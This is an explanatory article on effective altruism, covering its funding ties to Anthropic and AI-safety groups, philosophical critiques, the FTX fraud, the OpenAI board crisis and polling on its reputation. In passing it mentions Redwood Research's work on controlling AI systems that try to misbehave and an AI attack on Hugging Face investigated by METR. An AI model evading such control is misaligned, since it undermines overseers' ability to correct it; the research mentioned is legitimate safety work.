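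Amodei's denial is therefore believable as a statement about what he calls himself today, but it would be false as a claim about his past or his company. The family connections show that leaders of Anthropic and of the movement have known and trusted each other for years, but they don't show who influences whom. Karnofsky works for a company that his wife and brother-in-law run, so they have more obvious power over him than he has over them.

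### Who pays for safety research?

Several non-profits that study AI risk also have links to the movement. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, listed many of them in a hostile investigation in 2026. Its findings vary considerably between organisations.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters about AI, has the clearest financial tie. The Stanford Review reported that Coefficient Giving provides most of its funding. The institute would probably have to shrink drastically if its main donor left, so it has a reason to choose projects that the donor likes. Its choices of questions and participants therefore deserve close scrutiny. Forecasters' answers are still their own, and readers can check how the institute collected them.

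Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to misbehave, has several large donors, including Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. These funders don't always agree, which may give Redwood more freedom than a single donor would. But an organisation whose donors have similar worries still has little financial reason to question those worries.

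The Stanford Review linked METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, to effective altruism through personal ties and named no effective altruist donors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at university in 2015. METR began in 2022 as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation of an AI attack on the company Hugging Face, previously worked at Coefficient Giving and is married to Christiano. The newspaper also treated having an account on the effective altruism forum as evidence, but anyone can open one, including the movement's critics.

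METR says it takes no money from AI labs, according to *„Altruismul Eficient”, ideologia „Woke” și schemele șefilor AI* (Arvinte, 2026), a hostile Romanian article that relays New York Post reporting. That answers the worry that labs pay METR for a good result, but not the one about personal relationships. Christiano was one of the first five members of Anthropic's trust and is Amodei's former housemate. These ties became more important in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators from METR the kind of access employees have. A friendly evaluator could fail to report a problem at Anthropic. Having a second organisation without such ties check the same systems would reduce that risk.

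Money and jobs also connect the movement to Washington. The non-profit Horizon, which Open Philanthropy has funded, runs fellowships that place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fellows can help write policy, but the officials they work for have their own views and can ignore their advice. The placements therefore show that a funder has gained access to government. Finding out what the fellows changed would require tracing particular decisions.

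### The complaint that effective altruists captured AI policy

Many critics think these ties have let a small group decide which dangers governments worry about. A Semafor reporter argued in 2023 that effective altruists had built an "insular universe" of non-profits, conferences and forums to study AI. They had little contact with older civil society groups concerned about present harms such as racial bias and invasions of privacy. Effective altruists warned, for example, that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, but they rarely drew on the experience of people who already worked on biosecurity. The reporter added that this isolation suited OpenAI, because its own researchers could help define the risks without much outside challenge.

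Research on the field gives some support to this complaint. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky's institute and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote most of the early influential work on AI risk. Researchers and policymakers still use concepts the institutes promoted, such as "alignment". Only a minority of the institutes' members had a background in technical AI research, so critics worried that their ideas might not apply to real systems. Other scholars have called AI safety a "near-monoculture".

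The Stanford Review went further, accusing effective altruists of manipulating the response to the Hugging Face attack to gain influence over AI policy. Its evidence included a July 2026 open letter, organised with help from two non-profits with ties to the movement, that called on the government to slow the automation of AI development. It also noted that Anthropic was among the largest contributors to two members of Congress, one from each party, who introduced AI bills that month.

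This evidence shows that people in the movement were well organised and had allies, which is usual for successful campaigns. About 1,300 employees of leading AI labs signed the letter. An organiser can make signing easier but can't make that many people agree. The attack was real. Anthropic's political donations also have an ordinary explanation, since companies often give money to legislators who will regulate them. The Stanford Review conceded that the proposals "could very well serve to mitigate existential risk".

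People connected with the movement also disagree about what to do. Much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from effective altruists, as the company's employee pointed out on the forum. Supporters often readily admit that the movement had influence. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was initially put off by the movement's focus on AI, told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

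This influence falls well short of control over AI policy. Curi and Caputo reported in September 2026 that the White House was circulating a memo against the movement, which would not happen if the movement controlled that policy. Effective altruism paid for research that few others would fund, and its ideas spread partly because they had little competition. Its critics in civil society can reasonably object that their own concerns received less attention as a result.

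### The complaint that effective altruists sped up AI

Some people inside the movement have almost the opposite complaint, that effective altruists warned about powerful AI while helping to start the companies now racing to build it.

The earliest example is DeepMind, though its link was more to the rationalists than to effective altruism. Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. This was around 2010, before the Oxford group had adopted the name "effective altruism".

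People disagree about whether the $30 million grant made a difference to OpenAI. It was less than a quarter of 1% of the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested by 2023. Defenders of the grant argue that OpenAI would have existed anyway and would have raised money from others a little sooner, since it already had wealthy backers. Critics reply that early money can matter much more than its share of total funding, because a lab that can afford a few extra experiments is more likely to get the impressive result that attracts the next investor. They also doubt that OpenAI would have given up a board seat if it could easily have found the money elsewhere, although start-ups routinely offer seats to early backers.

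Karnofsky has acknowledged that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. The grant was a good decision only if his influence on the board outweighed any acceleration. Supporters say that he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, and that some good came of it, but they have kept the details confidential, so outsiders can't check this part of the defence.

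The complaint is more convincing for Anthropic. Investors close to the movement supplied much of its early money, and people who shared the movement's concerns founded and staffed it. Anthropic argues in its defence that a company concerned about safety has to build the most advanced systems to have any influence over how the technology develops. It also argues that competing on safety would push its rivals to improve, which it calls a "race to the top". Dubach thinks this second claim is getting harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has become.

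Anthropic's safety research may have done more good than its products have done harm by intensifying competition. Nobody can observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI, and commercial investors might have funded a similar rival without any help from effective altruists. But the race to the top was supposed to make competition safer, and in September 2026 Amodei argued that the risks had grown serious enough to justify a slowdown. Tallinn had already lost some confidence in companies' promises to govern themselves. After the 2023 crisis at OpenAI, he told Semafor that the world should not rely on voluntary arrangements inspired by effective altruism.

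## What are the main objections to effective altruism's ideas?

Some critics of effective altruism share its concern for the poor. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan harshly reviewed William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), but halfway through reading the book she had set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households in Kenya and Uganda. She doubted that the movement's calculations justified how heavily its members relied on them, and most of the philosophical objections start from a similar doubt.

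### Measurement and politics

Srinivasan complained that MacAskill hardly asks why the world is so unequal. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, made a similar complaint using the movement's own principles. Researchers can show that mosquito nets work by giving them to some villages and not others, but they can't randomly assign health systems to countries or trade rules to the world. Donors who insist on the best evidence will therefore choose small projects, even if political reform would do far more good. Reform can be worth attempting even when it is unlikely to succeed, because the gains can be so large. Lechterman's example is China's agricultural reforms, now credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty.

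He also argues that aid can cause harm. Free health services from abroad may relieve a government of the pressure to provide its own and draw skilled staff away from public agencies. GiveWell conceded in 2016 that it had "little sense" of how much this mattered for the Against Malaria Foundation.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, has published the most sustained reply. In *The institutional critique of effective altruism*, Berkey (2018) argues that if reform would do more good than bed nets, effective altruism already recommends reform, and the disagreement is only about the facts. If the critics want people to back reform even where it would do less good, he finds their position hard to believe. Knowledge at Wharton illustrated his reply with the example of a doctor on a battlefield, who should treat the wounded instead of just protesting against the war.

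Another philosopher, Alexander Dietz, thinks this misses the critics' point that effective altruists neglect obligations people have as a group. For example, citizens of a rich country might together owe it to poor farmers abroad to change unfair trade rules, even though no citizen can change them alone. In *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2019) denied that this was a plausible reading of the critics.

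The objection was stronger when the movement mostly recommended charities backed by randomised trials. Effective altruists now also spend heavily on policy and catastrophic risks, where no such trials exist. This makes them more vulnerable to Srinivasan's other objection, that their method is less useful the more political the problem is. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics by estimating her odds of becoming an MP at one in thirty and the expected value of her candidacy at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone could make the same calculation for a revolutionary. Lechterman doesn't think turning to politics is an easy solution either, because donors who want measurable results will prefer superficial reforms, and their money can reduce poorer people's political influence.

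### The power of donors

Lechterman's second argument would apply even if every grant worked. Many political philosophers now think that freedom requires more than being left alone. A slave whose kindly owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. People who get bed nets or medicine from a foreign donor depend, in a milder way, on the donor's goodwill. They have no say in who gets help, and the donor can withdraw it when a new study supports a different programme. Lechterman cites interviews with 60,000 people in 50 countries, in which those in severe poverty tended to stress powerlessness, shame and humiliation more than physical discomfort.

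Charities can also become dependent on the movement's ratings and donors. According to *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an article in the journal Radical Philosophy, the movement's ratings groups act as "king-makers" among animal organisations. It says that some organisations lose funding, others change their missions to suit the ratings, and many keep quiet for fear of offending donors.

Defenders can answer that a family is no freer without a mosquito net than with one donated by a stranger. Extreme poverty already gives employers, landlords and officials power over people, so relieving it may reduce that power. Cash grants like GiveDirectly's also let recipients choose what to buy, though Lechterman thinks they solve only part of the problem.

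All private donors have this kind of power, and giving less effectively wouldn't reduce it. Effective altruism differs because so many of its donors follow the same few evaluators. When one organisation directs more than $400 million a year, a change in its judgement can close programmes in several countries. Longer funding commitments and a formal say for recipients would help. But nobody can consult shrimp or people who haven't been born, so accountability is weakest in the causes furthest from the movement's origins.

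### Friends, family and country

MacAskill once visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with fistula, a severe childbirth injury. The women hugged him and thanked him. He later decided not to donate to the charity that supports the hospital, because he could help more people elsewhere and it was "arbitrary" that he had seen this problem and not another. Srinivasan replied that our friends and families are arbitrary in the same sense, and that such accidents become morally important once we build our lives around them. A person should comfort a bereaved friend because the friend is in distress, and it would be a mistake for that person even to ask whether they had done enough good elsewhere to justify the time.

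An Economist leader, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea* (2026), likewise complained that the movement's reasoning downplays duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) questioned whether benefits to different people can be weighed objectively, even though counting all lives equally sounds "obviously correct". That is a fair question, but anyone who sets a budget weighs people somehow. For example, a donor who gives only to local causes has put the value of helping foreigners at close to zero.

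The usual defence is that impartiality applies only to what a person sets aside for helping others. Someone who pledges 10% of their income can spend the other 90% on their children. Srinivasan thought this left the movement with little to say, because it either demands the most good possible, which is radical, or asks people to make things better, which everyone already accepts. A position in between is that people can decide for themselves how much to give and still try to do as much good as possible with that amount. This isn't a platitude, because most donors don't do it.

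It does leave open how large the amount should be. The drowning child argument suggests far more than 10%, and effective altruists don't agree on where special duties end. This lack of agreement matters more for governments, because they spend other people's money and have particular duties to their own citizens.

### Harm for a greater good

Early on, MacAskill encouraged some graduates to become bankers and give their salaries away. He estimated that a financier who donated $50,000 a year for 40 years could save about 580 lives. In his view, any harm the job did wasn't a reason to turn it down, because somebody else would have taken it anyway. He compared the banker to Oskar Schindler, who supplied munitions to the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill argued that if Schindler had refused, another manufacturer would have made the weapons and saved nobody.

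By 2015 MacAskill and his colleagues at 80,000 Hours had backed away from this argument. They had come to think a graduate who goes into banking may add to the number of bankers instead of replacing one, and they stopped recommending jobs they believed caused direct harm. Srinivasan was not satisfied, because they had changed their minds about the facts but not the principle. In her view, selling subprime mortgages is wrong even when the good effects outweigh the bad, because people are responsible for what they do with their lives as well as for the results.

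The Economist leader went further, recalling the French Revolution and Lenin and warning that people who believe they act for trillions of others may end up justifying atrocities. Many critics thought Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud showed that the danger was real.

Effective altruists reply that the definition of effective altruism doesn't include the idea that the end justifies the means. *Effective altruism*, a defence hosted by the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the common assumption that the movement is roughly utilitarianism applied to global poverty. A member can rule out fraud and violence completely, then do as much good as possible within those limits. Effective altruists also argue that harming people for the greater good rarely works, because those who try it tend to exaggerate the benefits and forget how much damage they do to trust.

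The first reply is better. The second makes the ban on fraud depend on another calculation, and people who commit fraud are often confident in their calculations. Firm limits matter most for longtermists, because almost any crime looks small next to the loss of all future generations.

### Shrimp welfare

Shrimp welfare is one of the movement's most ridiculed causes, and a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families". The campaigns are fairly modest. According to Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, one persuaded the British supermarket chain Tesco to pledge to ban removing shrimps' eyestalks and slaughtering them in ice slurry.

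The ridicule draws on a set of estimates that the group published for 11 farmed species. Rethink Priorities calls them "welfare ranges". An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, as a fraction of the same difference for a human. Nobody can measure this directly, so the researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 indirect signs, such as whether an animal can learn to suppress a habit that used to bring a reward. They combined the results in several models and adjusted them for the chance that the species is sentient at all. These are some of the estimates:

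| Species | Low (5th percentile) | Median | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* (2026), a broadly hostile account of the movement, DataRepublican divided 1 by 0.031, researchers' estimate for shrimps, and concluded that 32 shrimps have the same "moral weight" as one human. The post added that the researchers don't claim to set absolute ratios of worth. They explicitly reject this kind of reading. Asked whether one person equals about three chickens, they answer "No", because the estimates compare how intensely animals can feel at a given moment and leave out lifespan. Assuming that only pleasure and pain matter, and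 that a shrimp lives for one year and a human for 80, it would take about 2,600 shrimps to match one person's capacity for welfare over a lifetime.

Rethink Priorities did, however, design the estimates so that donors could compare help for animals with help for people. In its worked example, chickens have a tenth of a human's welfare range, and moving them out of cages relieves a quarter of the worst suffering they could feel. Each year out of a cage then counts as much as 0.025 years of healthy human life, so keeping 40 chickens out of cages for a year counts as much as one healthy year for a person. By the same method, a year of the worst possible suffering for 32 shrimps would be about as bad as one person losing a year of healthy life. This claim is much narrower than saying that 32 shrimps are worth one human being, but many people would reject it too.

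Critics have good reason to doubt the median estimate for shrimps. The estimates range from zero to more than the value for a human, few studies have tested whether shrimps are sentient, and the researchers, who call their estimates "placeholders", had to choose which models to trust. But a lower number may not avoid the conclusion. DataRepublican puts the number of shrimps farmed and killed each year at 400 billion or more. If the true figure were a hundredth of the median, the worst moments of that many shrimps would still count for as much as those of over 100 million people.

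The deeper dispute is about what to do when an argument leads to a conclusion most people find absurd. The Economist leader holds that such an argument must contain a hidden mistake. Its second example is some effective altruists' view that trillions of lives barely worth living would be better than billions of good ones. Rethink Priorities replies that human intuitions about what animals feel are poor evidence, especially when people dislike the practical consequences. Its researchers found it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but kept the result because they had no principled way to change it. Both attitudes can lead to mistakes. People once found it absurd to count the interests of slaves, but someone who never trusts their sense of absurdity has no protection against a bad premise.

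### Pascal's mugging

Longtermist arguments multiply much larger numbers by much smaller probabilities. The standard objection is a story called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a quadrillion lives in return. You think there is a one in a trillion chance he is telling the truth. Handing over the wallet still saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more.

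Srinivasan pointed to a calculation by Nick Bostrom that has the same structure. Bostrom estimated that the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he is right, and that a project lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The project then saves 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives in expectation. No programme for people alive today could save that many. Yet nobody could tell whether the project had lowered the risk by that much or raised it.

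One response is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to say how small is too small. If a million donors each cut the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, together they cut it by a full percentage point. Ignoring such small probabilities would wrongly treat each donor's contribution as worthless.

Longtermists more often reply that the relevant probabilities aren't tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the movement's forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years. DataRepublican claims that effective altruists need only show that the chance of extinction "isn't zero", but Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky both rejected that kind of argument in 2012.

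The reply applies to the probability that a catastrophe will happen. Donors also need to know the probability that their money will prevent it, which could be tiny even if the danger is great.

### Thorstad's argument

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts the longtermists' ethics and their use of expected value. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that reducing extinction risk may still be worth far less than they think, and that believing the risk is high weakens their case.

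Suppose that each century humanity survives has value v, and that the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

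Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The gain takes three steps to work out:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr.
2. Survival secures this century, worth v, and the chance of a future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r.
3. The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points and secures a future worth five centuries of value, for an expected gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point but secures a future worth fifty centuries, so the gain is the same. When the risk is higher, halving it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the survivors can expect a shorter future. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains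 only one extra century.

Thorstad tried changing the assumptions. If each century is better than the last, the value of reducing risk rises, but it rises much less for people who think the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century would still add only the value of five-ninths of a century.

The argument removes the astronomical numbers that make Pascal's mugging possible. But a century of human life is still worth a great deal, so safety work could still compete with GiveWell's grants if each dollar removes enough risk, as it can when donors count only people alive today.

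The main reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Many longtermists think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If we survive, the risk will fall to a very low level. Suppose the danger lasts two centuries at 20% each, then drops to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety by 1.6 percentage points (2 points, times the 80% chance of surviving the next century). Safety is worth 999v, so the gain is about 16v, which is 160 times as much as before. Thorstad's own calculations show how sensitive this is to the two assumptions:

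| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should do everything possible to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year, will almost certainly die before then, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

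Thorstad doubts that the period of danger will be short or that the later risk will be low enough, because new technology created the present risks and more of it could easily create worse ones. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that their accounts lack detail. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In that model, richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who fear extinction mostly blame technologies such as AI and engineered diseases.

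One version of the reply avoids these doubts. A superintelligent AI, if kept under control, might end the time of perils by managing every other risk. Thorstad set this possibility aside as too large for his paper, so his argument is least complete on AI, the subject longtermists now care about most. People who worry about AI for the sake of those alive today can accept his whole argument, because their concern doesn't depend on the distant future.

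### The eugenics charge

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, criticize longtermism by tracing its history. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. The first four are movements that hope technology will transform human beings, create superhuman intelligence or take us into space. Gebru and Torres argue, in a paper introduced by DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, that all seven overlap, that they helped make artificial general intelligence a goal of the AI industry, and that their values go back to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. On this view, the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both serve to excuse projects that harm people now.

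The link to eugenics is clearest in transhumanism, which also aims to improve the human population, but with technology rather than by controlling who has children. It is harder to see in effective altruism, whose central argument comes from Peter Singer's essay on famine. Effective altruists start from the premise that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, while eugenicists ranked people by their supposed worth. Even proof that effective altruism descended from eugenics wouldn't show that this premise is false or that mosquito nets don't work.

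The bundle also groups people who want opposite things. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) noted that the investor Marc Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Andreessen wants AI to advance faster, while many effective altruists want to slow it down.

History can still suggest where to look for bias. Effective altruists often use the quality-adjusted life year, a measure from health economics that counts a year of perfect health as 1. Srinivasan describes a scale on which a year of a blind person's life counts as 0.4. Curing blindness then looks very valuable, but saving a blind person's life looks less valuable than saving a sighted person's. The scores also depend on whom researchers ask. Dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39. Effective altruists didn't invent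 the measure and could drop it without giving up their principles, but as long as they use it to decide whom to save, they don't count everyone equally.

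## How did FTX and the OpenAI board crisis change its reputation?

Effective altruism grew steadily until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed with more than $8 billion of its customers' money missing. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. A year later OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruists for that too. Members lost trust in their leaders, and journalists became more hostile. Most of the public still hasn't heard of the movement.

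### How Bankman-Fried became a donor

Bankman-Fried met William MacAskill in 2013, while studying at MIT. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do the most good by earning to give in finance, so he joined the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he started the crypto trading firm Alameda Research with Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

TIME's March 2023 investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, describes how closely Alameda was tied to the movement. The founders planned to donate half of its profits, and almost all the early employees were effective altruists. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who gave to the movement's causes, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million in the cryptocurrency Ether. Without donors like these, Alameda would have needed months to raise close to that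 much, and on worse terms. Effective altruists gave Bankman-Fried his career plan, his first staff and much of his starting capital years before he made large grants to them.

### What the movement's leaders had heard

By April 2018 Alameda's managers wanted Bankman-Fried to resign as chief executive. Four of them confronted him and offered to buy his share if he did. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. Naia Bouscal, then an engineer at Alameda, told TIME that the firm had no clear record of its trades and didn't know how much money it had. Bankman-Fried refused, so the four managers resigned, along with about half of the 30 employees.

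Mac Aulay and others took their concerns about Bankman-Fried to MacAskill, Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead. At least three people spoke to MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. According to TIME's sources, the leaders heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Bouscal said MacAskill took Bankman-Fried's side. In emails TIME reviewed, another senior member wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

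Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported doubts about him before TIME did, within days of the collapse. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019. CEA looked into its dealings with Alameda that year, and one person it contacted said MacAskill conducted part of the inquiry himself.

Nobody who gave these warnings reported a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors say the fraud began in 2019, the year after the managers left. Some leaders also distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at CEA. A careful person could have heard everything she said without expecting Bankman-Fried to steal from customers.

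But the warnings were a good reason not to vouch for Bankman-Fried. In 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" Beckstead, who had heard the same warnings, became head of Bankman-Fried's main charitable fund.

After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed MacAskill along with everyone else. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions because CEA's parent organisation, Effective Ventures, had commissioned an independent investigation. The investigators later found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. TIME's complaint was that the leaders continued to promote Bankman-Fried despite having evidence of his dishonesty.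 It hadn't claimed that anyone there knew about the fraud, so the finding doesn't address its complaint.

### What FTX did with the money

Bankman-Fried started FTX in the spring of 2019, while still running Alameda. An exchange like FTX is supposed to keep customers' deposits available for withdrawal, but according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, there was no meaningful separation between those deposits and Alameda's own money. Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars of customers' deposits on Alameda's trading, his other investments, and political and charitable donations. FTX's new managers found that $2.2 billion had gone to Bankman-Fried himself through various entities (CoinDesk, 2023).

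Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him of seven charges in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history of the movement.

The FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months of 2022. About $33 million of that went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to CEA and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute. Effective Ventures later agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. The donations had helped people who knew nothing about the fraud, but some of the money had probably come from FTX customers without their consent.

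Critics draw different lessons from FTX's collapse. Techdirt blames the ideas, arguing that earning to give can encourage people to think the end justifies the means. The New Republic says that, after the collapse, Bankman-Fried admitted to a journalist that his altruism had been a noble cover for pursuing wealth and power. Effective altruists need firmer moral limits if he believed in the movement's ideas, or more careful checks on donors if he was pretending.

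The early history of Alameda fits the second explanation better. In their 2018 document, the managers wrote that Bankman-Fried would "distort the truth for his own gain". Most of those who resigned were also effective altruists, so accepting the movement's ideas had not stopped them from objecting. But those ideas may have made it easier for the leaders to excuse him. One person who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich.

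### Other scandals in 2023

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, one of the movement's most influential thinkers, apologised for a racist email he wrote in the 1990s. By March TIME had also published accounts from women who said the movement had a toxic culture of sexual harassment and abuse. These scandals received much less coverage than FTX, but they were harder for the movement to blame on an outsider's deception because they concerned the conduct of people within it.

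### Why people blamed effective altruism for Altman's dismissal

In 2023, the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The board's duty was to make sure that OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, even if investors lost money. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft. He returned within days, and two of the directors with links to effective altruism, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

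Semafor called the events at OpenAI the movement's second major crisis in a year. Three of the six directors had some connection to effective altruism, though Adam D'Angelo's was weak. Many effective altruists feared that companies were building powerful AI too quickly. The board gave the public little explanation for removing Altman, so it was natural to suspect that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI down.

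The votes and the stated reasons make this less likely. The three directors needed a fourth vote on the six-member board, that of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. He was sympathetic to some of the movement's views on AI but had helped to build the company. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Toner later said that he had withheld information and that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A board with no interest in effective altruism could dismiss a chief executive for that. But these directors may have been less willing to tolerate it because they thought they were overseeing a dangerous technology.

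Semafor's reporter also thought the directors had been incompetent. An early report suggested that they hadn't consulted lawyers or communications advisers before they acted. The reporter saw the same insularity in Bankman-Fried, who surrounded himself with effective altruists and ignored ordinary standards for managing risk. Even some of the movement's supporters thought the dismissal had backfired. Tallinn noted that people betting on a prediction market expected it to increase the risk from AI.

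Effective altruism's leaders heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and kept supporting him. The OpenAI directors made almost the opposite mistake. They decided that Altman had been dishonest with them and dismissed him before winning the support they needed from employees and investors. After FTX, the directors had good reason to take concerns about dishonesty seriously, but the public saw another disaster involving effective altruists.

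### What the public thinks

Polls give little support to Techdirt's claim that Bankman-Fried's fraud lowered the public's opinion of effective altruism, mainly because so few people know what it is.

Surveys can easily overstate how many people have heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, and 12% claimed to have heard of it (Jamie E and Moss, 2025, *Wave 2 of Pulse*). But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1% to 2% showed some knowledge of it, and less than 1% gave a clearly correct answer.

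Awareness doesn't seem to have risen much after FTX either. In late 2023, about one in five Americans told the polling company YouGov that they had heard of effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a response from Rethink Priorities, put the true figure at about 3%, or 1% on a stricter test. That was roughly the same as Rethink Priorities had found in May 2022, six months before the collapse. Awareness was also about the same in the 2025 wave of its Pulse survey as in an earlier wave, which questioned 4,890 adults in the summer of 2024.

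YouGov also found that 81% of people who said they had heard of effective altruism approved of it. But only about one in seven of them could have passed Rethink Priorities' test, and most of the others probably approved of the name rather than the movement.

People who know what effective altruism is are harder to survey, because a sample of 5,600 contains only about 55 to 110 of them. In 2025, between 65% and 70% of them had a positive opinion and between 20% and 28% a negative one, but these percentages could easily be wrong by ten points. Among those with the clearest understanding, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from people who had not. Most of those with a negative opinion knew about FTX.

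This suggests that the scandal did harm, but it doesn't prove that FTX changed anyone's mind. Some people may have first learned about effective altruism from news about the fraud, so they had no earlier opinion of it to change. A survey that questioned the same people before and after the collapse could separate the two effects. Awareness of FTX is also falling, from 19% of adults in 2024 to 16% in 2025.

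Rethink Priorities gave everyone else a short description of effective altruism that mentioned poverty, factory farming and AI. Of these people, 57% reacted positively, 36% were neutral and 7% reacted negatively. These answers show that most Americans don't object to the basic idea, but they are weaker evidence of its reputation because the description left out the scandals. Support had slipped slightly since 2024, most noticeably among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Half of Republicans liked the description, compared with 67% of Democrats.

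### What students think

Students' opinions are especially important to effective altruism because it recruits many of its members at universities. Rethink Priorities surveyed students about the movement between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX was constantly in the news. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or where they had heard of it.

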